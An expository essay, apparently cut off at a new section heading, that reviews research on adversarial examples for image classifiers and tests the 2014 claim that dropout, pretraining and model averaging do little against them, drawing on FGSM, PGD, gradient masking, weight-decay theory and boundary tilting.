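# Do dropout, pretraining and model averaging protect neural networks against adversarial examples?

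## Adversarial examples and the claim of 2014

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, an attacker might change a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that labelled the original correctly then gives the altered copy a different label, often with high confidence. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the effect in image classifiers and coined the term. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation and concluded from it that the standard methods for making networks generalise better do little against such inputs, but that a different kind of network can resist them. This conclusion is hard to test because a network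 can look resistant when the attack on it was merely poor.

The term "adversarial example" has since broadened. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers to include any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, and gives the example of an apple he photographed inside a mesh bag. The 2014 claim concerns the original, narrower sense, which covers only small changes to inputs that the model otherwise gets right.

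### Budgets and norms

The perturbation budget, written ε, sets a numerical limit on the size of the attacker's change. Which changes it permits depends on the norm used to measure size. Suppose a grey image has four pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and an attacker brightens every pixel by 0.1. The ℓ∞ norm of this change, its largest single entry, is 0.1. Its ℓ2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length, is 0.2, and its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, is 0.4. If the attacker instead brightens only one pixel, by 0.4, all three norms equal 0.4. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 therefore allows the first change but not the second, even though both have the same ℓ1 norm.

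The difference between the norms grows with the number of pixels. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so moving every pixel by 0.25 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.25 but an ℓ2 norm of 7. Goodfellow used MNIST to argue against ℓ2. Leaving out the ones, he found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in ℓ2, while a copy of a 4 with random shifts of up to 0.3 per pixel was 4.8 from its original and still a 4. An ℓ2 budget large enough to allow this noise would also let an attacker turn one digit into another. In ℓ∞, the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart, well above the noise limit of 0.3. Most published figures use ℓ∞. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the customary budget is 8/255 (about 0.031), or eight steps on the usual 0–255 pixel scale.

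Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack perturbs them within a stated budget.

### One step or many

Training a network means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network does worse at matching input x to its correct label y. An attacker holds θ fixed and changes x to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in a single move:

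x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ J gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel brightens. The sign function keeps only the sign of each value, so every pixel moves by exactly ε, up or down, in the direction of increasing loss. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, no other perturbation within the same ℓ∞ limit raises the loss more. This isn't guaranteed for a deep network, because the gradient describes the loss only near x and may change over a full step of ε.

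Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects for this by taking many small steps and measuring the slope afresh at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is a step size smaller than ε, and Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. With its weights unchanged, one of their CIFAR-10 networks had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, all at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

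The difference can be much larger than ten points. *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* (2023) reports that a network trained on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 correctly classified 97.1% of FGSM-perturbed images but only 1.5% of PGD-perturbed ones. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), this happens because training against a one-step attack has two different solutions. The network can become insensitive to small changes around each input, as intended, or its loss surface can curve near each input so that the single step produces a harmless perturbation while damaging ones remain in other directions. The second solution weakens the attack without making the network more robust, and even undefended models easily classify the FGSM examples made against such networks.

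The switch from one solution to the other can be abrupt. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named it "catastrophic overfitting", and *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around the thirteenth pass through the data, accuracy under PGD collapses just as accuracy under FGSM jumps, so an evaluator who ran only FGSM would wrongly conclude that the model had become more robust.

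### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

The general name for this failure is gradient masking. A network appears robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to the adversarial examples that exist. This can happen by accident, and Croce and Hein (2020) describe one way in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, because the ranking of the classes stays the same. But the probability of the top class then rounds to 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to 0, and PGD has no direction in which to move. They found a CIFAR-10 network with almost exactly this defect. Its accuracy was 79.67% under a gradient attack on the usual loss (ℓ∞, ε = 0.031), but 40.22% under a more varied set of attacks. So a training method that only makes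 a network's outputs more extreme may raise its measured robustness without moving the boundary between classes.

Masking was common among published defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of these completely and the other partially. They also listed symptoms of masking: a one-step attack beats an iterated one, an attack that ignores gradients beats one that uses them, or an attack allowed unlimited perturbation fails to bring accuracy to zero. For defences that inject randomness at test time, they averaged the gradient over many random draws to cancel the noise.

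That last trick is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Adaptive attacks became the accepted standard for testing defences, but evaluations still fell short. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences, almost all of which their proposers had already tested adaptively, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They believe that designing such attacks cannot be automated.

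Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, now the usual standard test, automatically runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and one that searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark in the field. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test, and it should be read as one, because it can show that a model is not robust but can't rule out that an attack built for that model would succeed.

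A robustness figure is therefore meaningful only when reported with its attack, norm and budget. A successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, but other attacks may succeed where one fails, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Certified robustness avoids this problem by proving mathematically that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction on a given input, though the proof holds only for its stated norm and budget.

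### Regularisers and adversarial training

A model overfits when it fits accidental features of its training examples and so does worse on new ones. Methods that reduce overfitting are called regularisation. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, so that no unit can depend on particular others being present. Pretraining first trains a network on other data or another task, often without labels in the years before 2014, and then continues training from the resulting weights on the task of interest. Model averaging combines several models by averaging either their predictions (an ensemble) or their weights. A weight penalty, or weight decay, adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the weights. These methods are generic regularisers in that they aim to improve accuracy on ordinary test data, and their objectives do not include an attacker.

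Adversarial training does put the attacker into the objective, which makes it the natural yardstick for the others. At each step the trainer generates adversarial examples against the current model and then adjusts the parameters to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two levels:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which Mądry and colleagues carry out with PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attack's output. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used FGSM for the inner part and weighted clean and perturbed inputs equally. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, this cut a network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, although Goodfellow later acknowledged that attacks with more computation could break models trained this way. The PGD version has held up better against later attacks.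 When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, it kept 44.04% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, three points below the reported figure, and later training methods have achieved higher robust accuracy. PGD training lowered the model's clean accuracy to about 87%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after standard training (on unperturbed data only).

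### How the claim arose

Biggio and colleagues published gradient-based attacks on classifiers earlier in 2013, but the paper by Szegedy and colleagues drew the attention of deep-learning researchers. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that produced that label, and they found one for every sample they tried in every network they studied. These perturbations were far more damaging than random noise. On MNIST, perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hardly readable, still left 51% of the images correctly classified.

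More puzzlingly, some adversarial examples also fooled a network trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves and trained networks of the same design on each. They then took adversarial images made for the first network and enlarged the perturbations to an average of 0.1 per pixel. The second network misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. Because the two networks had no training examples in common, the same accidents of sampling could not explain their shared errors, and Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples were "not just the results of overfitting". They had no firm explanation, but guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare yet lie close to almost every input, much like the rational numbers among the reals.

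According to Goodfellow and colleagues, people had speculated by 2014 that adversarial examples were due to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with too little model averaging and too little regularisation of purely supervised learning. On that view, averaging many networks should cancel out the quirks of any single one, and pretraining or dropout should constrain a network more tightly than labels alone do. This is probably why the 2014 claim covers those three methods.

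Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the whole diagnosis. They argued that networks are too linear, and that in a linear model with many inputs, many tiny changes to the inputs add up to a large change in the output. They claimed that generic regularisation strategies such as dropout, pretraining and model averaging "do not confer a significant reduction in ...", but that changing to a nonlinear family of models, such as RBF (radial basis function) networks, can reduce it significantly. Units in an RBF network respond most strongly to inputs near a learned centre, and the response fades with distance. From these claims they inferred a tension between ease of training and resistance to perturbation, because designers keep networks close to linear to make them easy to train, and this linearity makes them vulnerable. They thought better optimisation methods might one day resolve the tension by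 making it possible to train more nonlinear models.

The claim gives no threshold for "significant", and "can" means only that some nonlinear family helps. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ensemble directly, and many of the networks in this early work had been trained with dropout, but they report no separate experiment on pretraining. One successful attack is enough to show that a regularised network is still vulnerable, even if the attack is as crude as the FGSM they used, but showing that an RBF network resists requires a stronger one.

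The models they attacked were mostly simple ones. Softmax regression computes one linear score per class and turns the scores into probabilities. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its input, so that the whole is linear in pieces. They also attacked a shallow RBF network on MNIST. The baselines against which the rest of the argument runs are these, all under FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget:

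| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Both datasets have ten classes, so guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time. Under attack, the maxout network on MNIST, which misclassifies around 1% of clean digits, does no better than guessing, and softmax regression does worse. A budget of 0.25 is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or blank, and people can still read the perturbed digits easily. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled data, so it is not comparable with the later convention of 8/255. Three years later, Mądry and colleagues found much the same fragility in a different MNIST network, which after standard training had an accuracy of 99.2%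 on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3.

With error rates this close to the maximum, the comparison could also miss real improvements. A regulariser that doubled the perturbation needed to fool a network, say from 0.05 to 0.1, might not lower the error rate at ε = 0.25 at all.

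## Why small changes add up in linear models, and what weight penalties do

A two-class linear classifier computes a single score for each input, z = w·x + b. The vector w holds one weight per input feature, the dot product w·x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Logistic regression also turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). In a model this simple, we can calculate exactly how much damage an attacker can do and how much of it a weight penalty can prevent. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on the first calculation. The second counts against their claim about generic regularisers, because a weight penalty is a generic regulariser and can protect a linear model.

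### How tiny changes add up

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation η to the input. The score becomes

w·(x + η) + b = (w·x + b) + w·η

so the attack shifts the score by w·η, whatever the image. To raise the score as far as an ℓ∞ budget allows, the attacker adds ε to every feature with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every feature with a negative one, which is η = ε · sign(w). Each feature then contributes ε times the absolute value of its weight, and the total shift is

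ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn

where n is the number of features and m is the mean absolute weight. Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount. FGSM produces exactly this perturbation in logistic regression, so it is an optimal attack there.

For an MNIST-sized image, n = 784. If m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. An image with a score of 2, which the model assigns to the correct class with probability 0.88, drops to a score of −1.92 and a probability of 0.13. Each pixel contributes an average of 0.005 to the shift. If the attacker chose the signs of the pixel changes at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.14 for weights of equal size.

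The shift in a linear model's output grows with the number of features while the budget ε stays fixed, so a model with enough inputs can be vulnerable to changes however small. Goodfellow and colleagues found this troubling because ordinary digital images store only 256 levels per pixel, so a classifier should ignore finer differences. They called the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages inside other data, because the model responds only to the signal that lines up with its weights, even when the image contains much larger signals. Their logistic regression model, trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits altered by FGSM at ε = 0.25.

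Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score also grows with n. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, w·x grows in proportion to n, just as the attacker's shift does, so their ratio stays constant. They checked this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies n by more than 50, and training a linear classifier at each size. The ℓ2 norm of the perturbation that fooled the classifier on 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases.

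The objection is sound for enlarged images, because each new pixel repeats its neighbours and adds as much to the score as to the shift. It has less force when the extra features are unrelated, because their contributions to the score partly cancel while the attacker's all push in the same direction. So high dimension can make a linear model fragile but doesn't have to. Tanay and Griffin also showed a case without this fragility, using 100 × 100 pixel images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was either all black or all white. A linear classifier trained on these images gave the left half weights near zero and spread its weight evenly over the right half. To change its decision, an attacker has to turn the whole right half past mid-grey, which would also change how a person classifies the image.

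The distance to the decision boundary measures robustness more directly than the shift does. In ℓ∞ that distance is the absolute score divided by ‖w‖₁. In the worked example it is 2/39.2, or about 0.05, and any larger budget is enough to flip the label. Halving every weight and b would halve both the score and the shift but leave the distance unchanged, so small weights don't protect a model by themselves. A weight penalty helps only if training with it produces a different boundary.

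### A penalty inside the loss and a penalty outside it

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and call M = y(w·x + b) the margin. It is positive when the model is right and grows as the model becomes more confident. Standard training of logistic regression minimises the average of log(1 + e⁻ᴹ). An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can reduce every margin by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimises the average of

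log(1 + exp(−(M − ε‖w‖₁)))

No inner search is necessary, because the formula already contains the worst perturbation. An L1 penalty, which is weight decay based on the ℓ1 norm, uses the same quantity in a different place:

log(1 + exp(−M)) + λ‖w‖₁

The position matters because the logistic loss flattens out at large margins. Suppose ε‖w‖₁ is 3.92, as before. The attack raises the loss from 0.13 to 2.06 for an image with a margin of 2, but only from almost zero to 0.002 for an image with a margin of 10. An L1 penalty with λ = ε would add 3.92 in either case. Adversarial training therefore stops pushing the weights down once the model classifies its training images correctly by a large margin, but the L1 penalty keeps doing so. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that L1 decay is more pessimistic than adversarial training. They thought it overestimates the attacker even more with several classes,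 because it treats each class's score as if the attacker could perturb it separately, when usually no single perturbation has the worst effect on every score.

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, disputed how often the inner penalty fades. It fades only when margins are large compared with ε‖w‖₁, which requires a small ε. When they trained a model on 3s and 7s with FGSM at ε = 0.25, most of the training took place in the steep part of the loss, where log(1 + eᶻ) is close to z. There the inner term acts like a penalty added outside the loss, so adversarial training amounts to an L1 penalty. They also found that the formula printed in 2014 omits a label, which makes the perturbation help the model on one of the two classes.

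### When a penalty is equivalent to an attacker

For support vector machines the connection is exact. A linear support vector machine replaces the logistic loss with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − M), which is zero once the margin exceeds 1 and rises in a straight line below that. It normally adds a penalty on the norm of w. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty is the same thing as training against an attacker who perturbs the training data. Minimising

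c‖w‖\* + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

gives the same classifier as minimising the largest total hinge loss that an attacker can cause by moving the training points, when the sizes of all the moves add up to at most c.

The star marks the dual norm, which is the largest value of w·η over all perturbations η of size 1. For ℓ∞ perturbations the dual is the ℓ1 norm, as in the derivation above, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. An L1 penalty therefore corresponds to an ℓ∞ attacker. An L2 penalty, the usual form of weight decay, corresponds to an ℓ2 attacker. (Weight decay normally squares the norm, which changes the right value of the coefficient but not the set of solutions.)

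Moving a point by a distance d lowers its margin by at most d‖w‖\*, and the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls, so a total budget of c adds at most c‖w‖\* to the total loss. If no linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly, the attacker can always reach this maximum, because at least one training point lies on the wrong side of the boundary. There the loss rises exactly as fast as the margin falls, so using the whole budget on that point adds exactly c‖w‖\*.

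This protection is limited because the training points share a single perturbation budget, whereas an attacker at test time gets a new budget for every image. Xu and colleagues note that allowing each of N training points a budget of c can require a penalty N times as large. With 10,000 training images, a coefficient chosen for good clean accuracy might correspond to a negligible perturbation per image. The theorem also covers only perturbations of the training data, so it does not guarantee robustness on new inputs. A generic regulariser can therefore defend a linear model if its norm fits the attack and its coefficient is large enough, but the usual way of choosing the coefficient does not ensure that it is.

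### Tests on handwritten digits

In the earliest measurements, Szegedy and colleagues trained softmax regression on MNIST with three strengths of L2 weight decay and searched for the smallest perturbations that would make each model misclassify every training image. They measured perturbation size as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by 28.

| Weight decay λ | Test error | Mean distortion needed |
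|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| 10⁻² | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.14 |

Stronger decay made the model harder to fool, as the theory predicts when an L2 penalty meets an ℓ2 attack. The first hundredfold increase raised the distortion needed to fool the model by about 60% and test error by only two percentage points. The second raised the distortion by another 40% but more than doubled the error. Szegedy and colleagues had chosen λ = 1 as an extreme case, and their search still found adversarial examples.

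They also tested each model on the images made for the others. The model with λ = 10⁻⁴ misclassified all the images made for it, but those images barely affected the more strongly regularised models. Error on the training images rose from 21.2% to 22.7% for the model with λ = 1, and from 10% to 11.7% for the model with λ = 10⁻². Part of the reason is that these perturbations were the smallest of the three sets. But the result also suggests that the model with the weakest penalty had flaws of its own that a stronger penalty would have removed.

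Galloway, Tanay and Taylor went back to the logistic regression on 3s and 7s, because Goodfellow and colleagues had used its 99% error as evidence for the linear explanation without reporting how the same model fares with weight decay. They started training from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, and continued with an L2 penalty. FGSM error at ε = 0.25 fell to 59%, while clean error rose from 1.6% to 4%. Most of this came from the starting point, which on its own reduced the error under attack by 39 points at a clean error of about 5.2%. But they got comparable results from random starting weights with a much stronger penalty:

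| Training of logistic regression, MNIST 3 versus 7 | Clean error | FGSM error, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model of Goodfellow and colleagues | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 decay, started from the class means | 4% | 59% |
| L2 decay, random start, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 decay, random start, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| FGSM training at ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

Because FGSM is the optimal attack here, gradient masking cannot explain these figures. The penalties clearly helped, and the L1 penalty, whose norm fits the attack, helped more than L2. Adversarial training still did best at the same clean error. A 59% error rate is worse than random guessing between two classes, so the model with that rate is not robust at this budget. Galloway and colleagues respond that ε = 0.25 is a severe test. They consider some of the digits perturbed along their model's gradient ambiguous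 even to a person, with a 3 visibly emerging from a 7. Results are better at ε = 0.1. A companion paper, *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018), reports that a classifier using the difference of class means as its weights, with no further training, correctly classified 94.8% of clean digits and 80.1% of FGSM-perturbed ones.

A strong L2 penalty produces much the same classifier as one based on the class means. The penalty keeps the weights so small that all the scores stay near zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line. Every training image then affects the weights equally, including those the model already classifies well, and together they point the weight vector from one class mean to the other. With a weak penalty, the weights grow, the loss flattens for the easy images, and a few difficult images near the boundary determine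 the weight vector's direction.

Training with FGSM, or with a very strong L1 penalty, left the model with a few large weights and the rest near zero. This keeps ‖w‖₁ low, but an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount can target the ones with large weights. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor reduced the FGSM-trained model to chance accuracy by setting about twenty pixels to full brightness. They preferred the model with L2 decay because it held up reasonably well against both attacks, even though its error under FGSM was higher.

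### Boundary tilting

These results don't explain why an ordinary linear classifier is so much more fragile than one based on the class means, yet only slightly more accurate. Tanay and Griffin argue that training can tilt the decision boundary until it lies very close to the data.

In a simple example, the data have two features. The first, x₁, determines the class, with one class clustered around x₁ = −1 and the other around x₁ = +1. The second, x₂, carries no information about the class and hardly varies, with typical values of about ±0.001. A classifier that uses x₁ alone as its score has its boundary at x₁ = 0, so an attacker has to move a typical point by a distance of 1 to cross it. A second classifier uses the score x₁ + 100x₂. On ordinary data the added term is only about 0.1 in size, so almost every point keeps its label. But an attacker can now flip a point at x₁ = 1 by lowering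 x₂ by just over 0.01, a change about a hundred times smaller. The new boundary runs almost parallel to the thin strip on which the data lie. It still separates the two classes, but it passes close to every point in the x₂ direction, along which real data hardly vary.

Such a tilt barely changes accuracy on ordinary test data. Tanay and Griffin calculated the effect for normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and 10⁻⁶ in the other. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changed only 0.2% of the labels. The same geometry implies that this tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point. Someone who chooses the strength of a regulariser by accuracy on ordinary data would therefore have almost no reason to prefer the less tilted boundary.

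On this account, training tilts the boundary because thin directions help to fit awkward examples. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their black-and-white images with pure noise, so that half of the corrupted images had the wrong label. A regularised support vector machine did not fit the wrong labels, and the angle between its weights and the difference of class means was no more than 3% of a right angle. Without regularisation, it classified every training image correctly, including the noise, but its weights turned through 97% of a right angle to do so. Barely visible, noise-like perturbations could then fool it. The two models were equally linear and differed only in overfitting.

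Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines on real 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation. As regularisation weakened, the angle between the classifier and one based on class means grew steadily, from 5% to 92% of a right angle. Test error was lowest in the middle of the range. Up to that point, weaker regularisation made the classifier more accurate as well as more vulnerable. Beyond it, test error rose again as the model fitted its training set perfectly, so the extra vulnerability brought no benefit. Tanay and Griffin attribute the strongest adversarial examples to this last range, and suspect that those of deep networks have the same origin, because they too are faint and look like noise. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had described the worst perturbation of the 3-versus-7 model as having no recognisable relation to the digits. Tanay and Griffin disagree,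 because they see a blurred 3 minus a blurred 7 in that model's weights, much as in a classifier based on class means. They regard its adversarial examples as a different and weaker kind than those of deep networks.

If they are right about deep networks, adversarial examples are partly a problem of overfitting, and the right regulariser should reduce them. Galloway and colleagues agree, and say that most adversarial examples seen in practice come from overfitting. The main evidence against this view is that adversarial examples transfer between models. The companion paper replies that overfitting need not be random when very large networks learn from the same data by the same procedure. This only partly explains the errors shared by networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on separate halves of MNIST. Both halves have the same thin directions, such as pixels near the border that are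 almost always blank, but this does not explain why the two networks should tilt the same way along them.

### From linear models to deep networks

The two-feature example also shows why ordinary weight decay might remove tilt in one setting and leave it in another. The upright classifier has weights of 1 and 0, whose squares sum to 1. The tilted one has weights of 1 and 100, whose squares sum to 10,001, so an L2 penalty strongly favours the upright boundary. But if someone first rescales x₂ to vary as much as x₁, a common preparation step, the same tilted boundary needs a weight of only 0.1 on the rescaled feature. The squares of its weights then sum to 1.01, so the penalty is almost the same for both boundaries.

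Tanay and Griffin found the same effect on the 3s and 7s. They normalised each pixel to equal variance and chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy. Clean error fell to 1.2%, but the weights turned through 95% of a right angle, more than in any of the seven models trained on raw pixels. After whitening, a more thorough rescaling that equalises the variance in every direction, perturbations of size around 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to change the label. They concluded that L2 regularisation prevents this kind of adversarial example only when it acts directly on pixel values. Every layer of a deep network after the first works on learned features, whose scale has no fixed relation to distances in pixel space. They said they did not know how to regularise such networks effectively, or whether it was possible.

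Deep networks also have a problem of scale. If a network has l layers of rectified linear units (which output either zero or their input) and no constant terms, halving every weight divides all the outputs by 2ˡ without changing any decision. A weight penalty therefore has to work indirectly, as in the linear case. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor argue that it keeps the outputs small, so that correctly classified images continue to contribute to the loss. This is plausible, but there is no guarantee like the one Xu and colleagues give.

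In a brief experiment on deep networks in the 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the FGSM training of their maxout network with an L1 penalty on its first layer. A coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller than their ε, was already too strong and left the network with more than 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but gave no regularisation benefit. An L1 penalty on one layer is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training as a regulariser. The paper doesn't report the penalised networks' error rates under attack, so we can learn little about their robustness from this experiment. One of the smaller coefficients could have made the network somewhat harder to fool without improving its clean accuracy.

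Galloway, Tanay and Taylor tested L2 weight decay on CIFAR-10 with a small four-layer convolutional network of about 185,000 parameters, which they attacked with twenty steps of PGD in ℓ∞. At budgets below 16/255, decay usually raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points, with the largest gain, 6.8 points, at 5/255. Above 16/255 the network without decay was more accurate, but by then accuracy had fallen to about 15%. The much larger PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues was more accurate than the small network with decay at the usual budget of 8/255, and the small network overtook it only beyond about 40/255.

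The small network did relatively well against changes to a limited number of pixel values. When the experimenters swapped 26% of the values at random, it kept 63.1% accuracy, compared with 31.7% for the network of Mądry and colleagues and 15.4% for the same large architecture after standard training. But random swaps are corruption, not an attack. A gradient-based attack that could alter 1% of the values succeeded nearly as often against the small network (26.9%) as against the large one (28.4%).

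None of these CIFAR-10 figures isolates the effect of weight decay. Both versions of the small network appear to have had PGD training too, so the gain of 3 to 6 points measures what decay adds to adversarial training. The companion paper's most striking result has the same limitation, because it comes from a small network trained with both L2 decay and PGD examples. That network keeps about 40% accuracy under fifty steps of PGD at 8/255, but its clean accuracy is only 56%.

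The reply therefore succeeds against the 2014 claim for linear models, where a well-chosen penalty lowered the error under an optimal attack by 40 points or more while reducing clean accuracy by a few points. That is a significant reduction, although the models were still far from safe at ε = 0.25. The idea that weight decay could do the same for deep networks remains a hypothesis. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt along thin directions. If so, tilt could matter in deep networks even though weight decay corrects it poorly.

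Large networks may also train poorly under the penalties that helped on MNIST, which were far stronger than those in normal use. When Galloway and colleagues retrained Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 architecture with ten to a hundred times its usual weight decay and no other changes, clean accuracy never exceeded 30%. They took this as a reason to start with smaller networks that can be trained under a strong penalty, and to add capacity gradually.

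## Dropout and random noise

Dropout limits overfitting by switching off units at random during training. At each training step, every unit in the chosen layers is switched off with a fixed probability δ, often 0.5. The pattern of units that stay on is called a mask. The step adjusts the weights of the remaining network, and the next step draws a new mask. Each remaining unit's output is multiplied by 1/(1 − δ), so that its average over many masks equals its original value. With δ = 0.5, an output of 3 becomes 0 half the time and 6 the other half. At test time, every unit stays on.

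*Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2020) gives two common explanations of why dropout helps on ordinary data. One is that dropout prevents units from depending on one another. The other is that every mask defines a different thinned network, so the full network at test time approximates the average of a vast number of them. Both explanations might suggest that a network trained to work with half its units missing should also cope with a slightly altered image, though neither deals with deliberate attacks.

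### What dropout penalises

For linear models we can calculate what dropout does on average. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, applied it to the input features of generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. Dropping features at random leaves the average score w·x + b unchanged but spreads individual scores around it, with a variance of

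δ/(1 − δ) · Σⱼ xⱼ²wⱼ²

The logistic loss curves upwards, so this spread raises the average loss. Training with dropout therefore amounts to standard training plus a penalty, which for each training example is approximately

½ · δ/(1 − δ) · p(1 − p) · Σⱼ xⱼ²wⱼ²

where p is the model's predicted probability for one of the two classes. The approximation is generally close, though it underestimates the penalty for very confident predictions.

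This is an L2 penalty that adapts to the data. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the predicted probability p is close to 0 or 1, and the factor xⱼ² means that a weight is penalised only in examples where its feature is active. Dropout therefore allows large weights on rare but informative features, such as unusual words in a document. Wager and colleagues simulated data with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. On test examples that contained a useful feature, dropout reached 73% accuracy, compared with 66% for ordinary L2 regularisation.

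The dropout penalty multiplies each weight by the size of its feature, which helps on ordinary data but can be a weakness under attack. A pixel that is blank in every training image adds nothing to the penalty, however large its weight, yet an attacker can brighten it. The two-feature example of boundary tilting has the same problem. On the raw features, ordinary weight decay penalizes the tilted boundary much more than the upright one. The dropout penalty, however, multiplies the tilted classifier's weight of 100 by a feature of only about 0.001, so the sum in the penalty is 1 for the upright classifier and 1.01 for the tilted one. Rescaling x₂ doesn't change the penalty, because the weight shrinks as the feature grows. Dropout on the inputs therefore does almost nothing to discourage a tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary.

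Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs would discourage large weights. Wager and colleagues show that noise with standard deviation σ acts approximately as a penalty of ½σ² · p(1 − p) · ‖w‖₂², which depends on the raw size of the weights w.

Researchers disagree about how far any of this carries over to deep networks. *On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) calls studies that express dropout as a regulariser on the original loss "ill-founded" and says the approximation does not apply in general. For generalised linear models, the dropout loss splits exactly into the original loss and a penalty, and only the formula for the penalty is approximate. For deep networks, the penalty is at best a guide, and only experiments can show how these networks behave under attack.

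### Random damage and chosen damage

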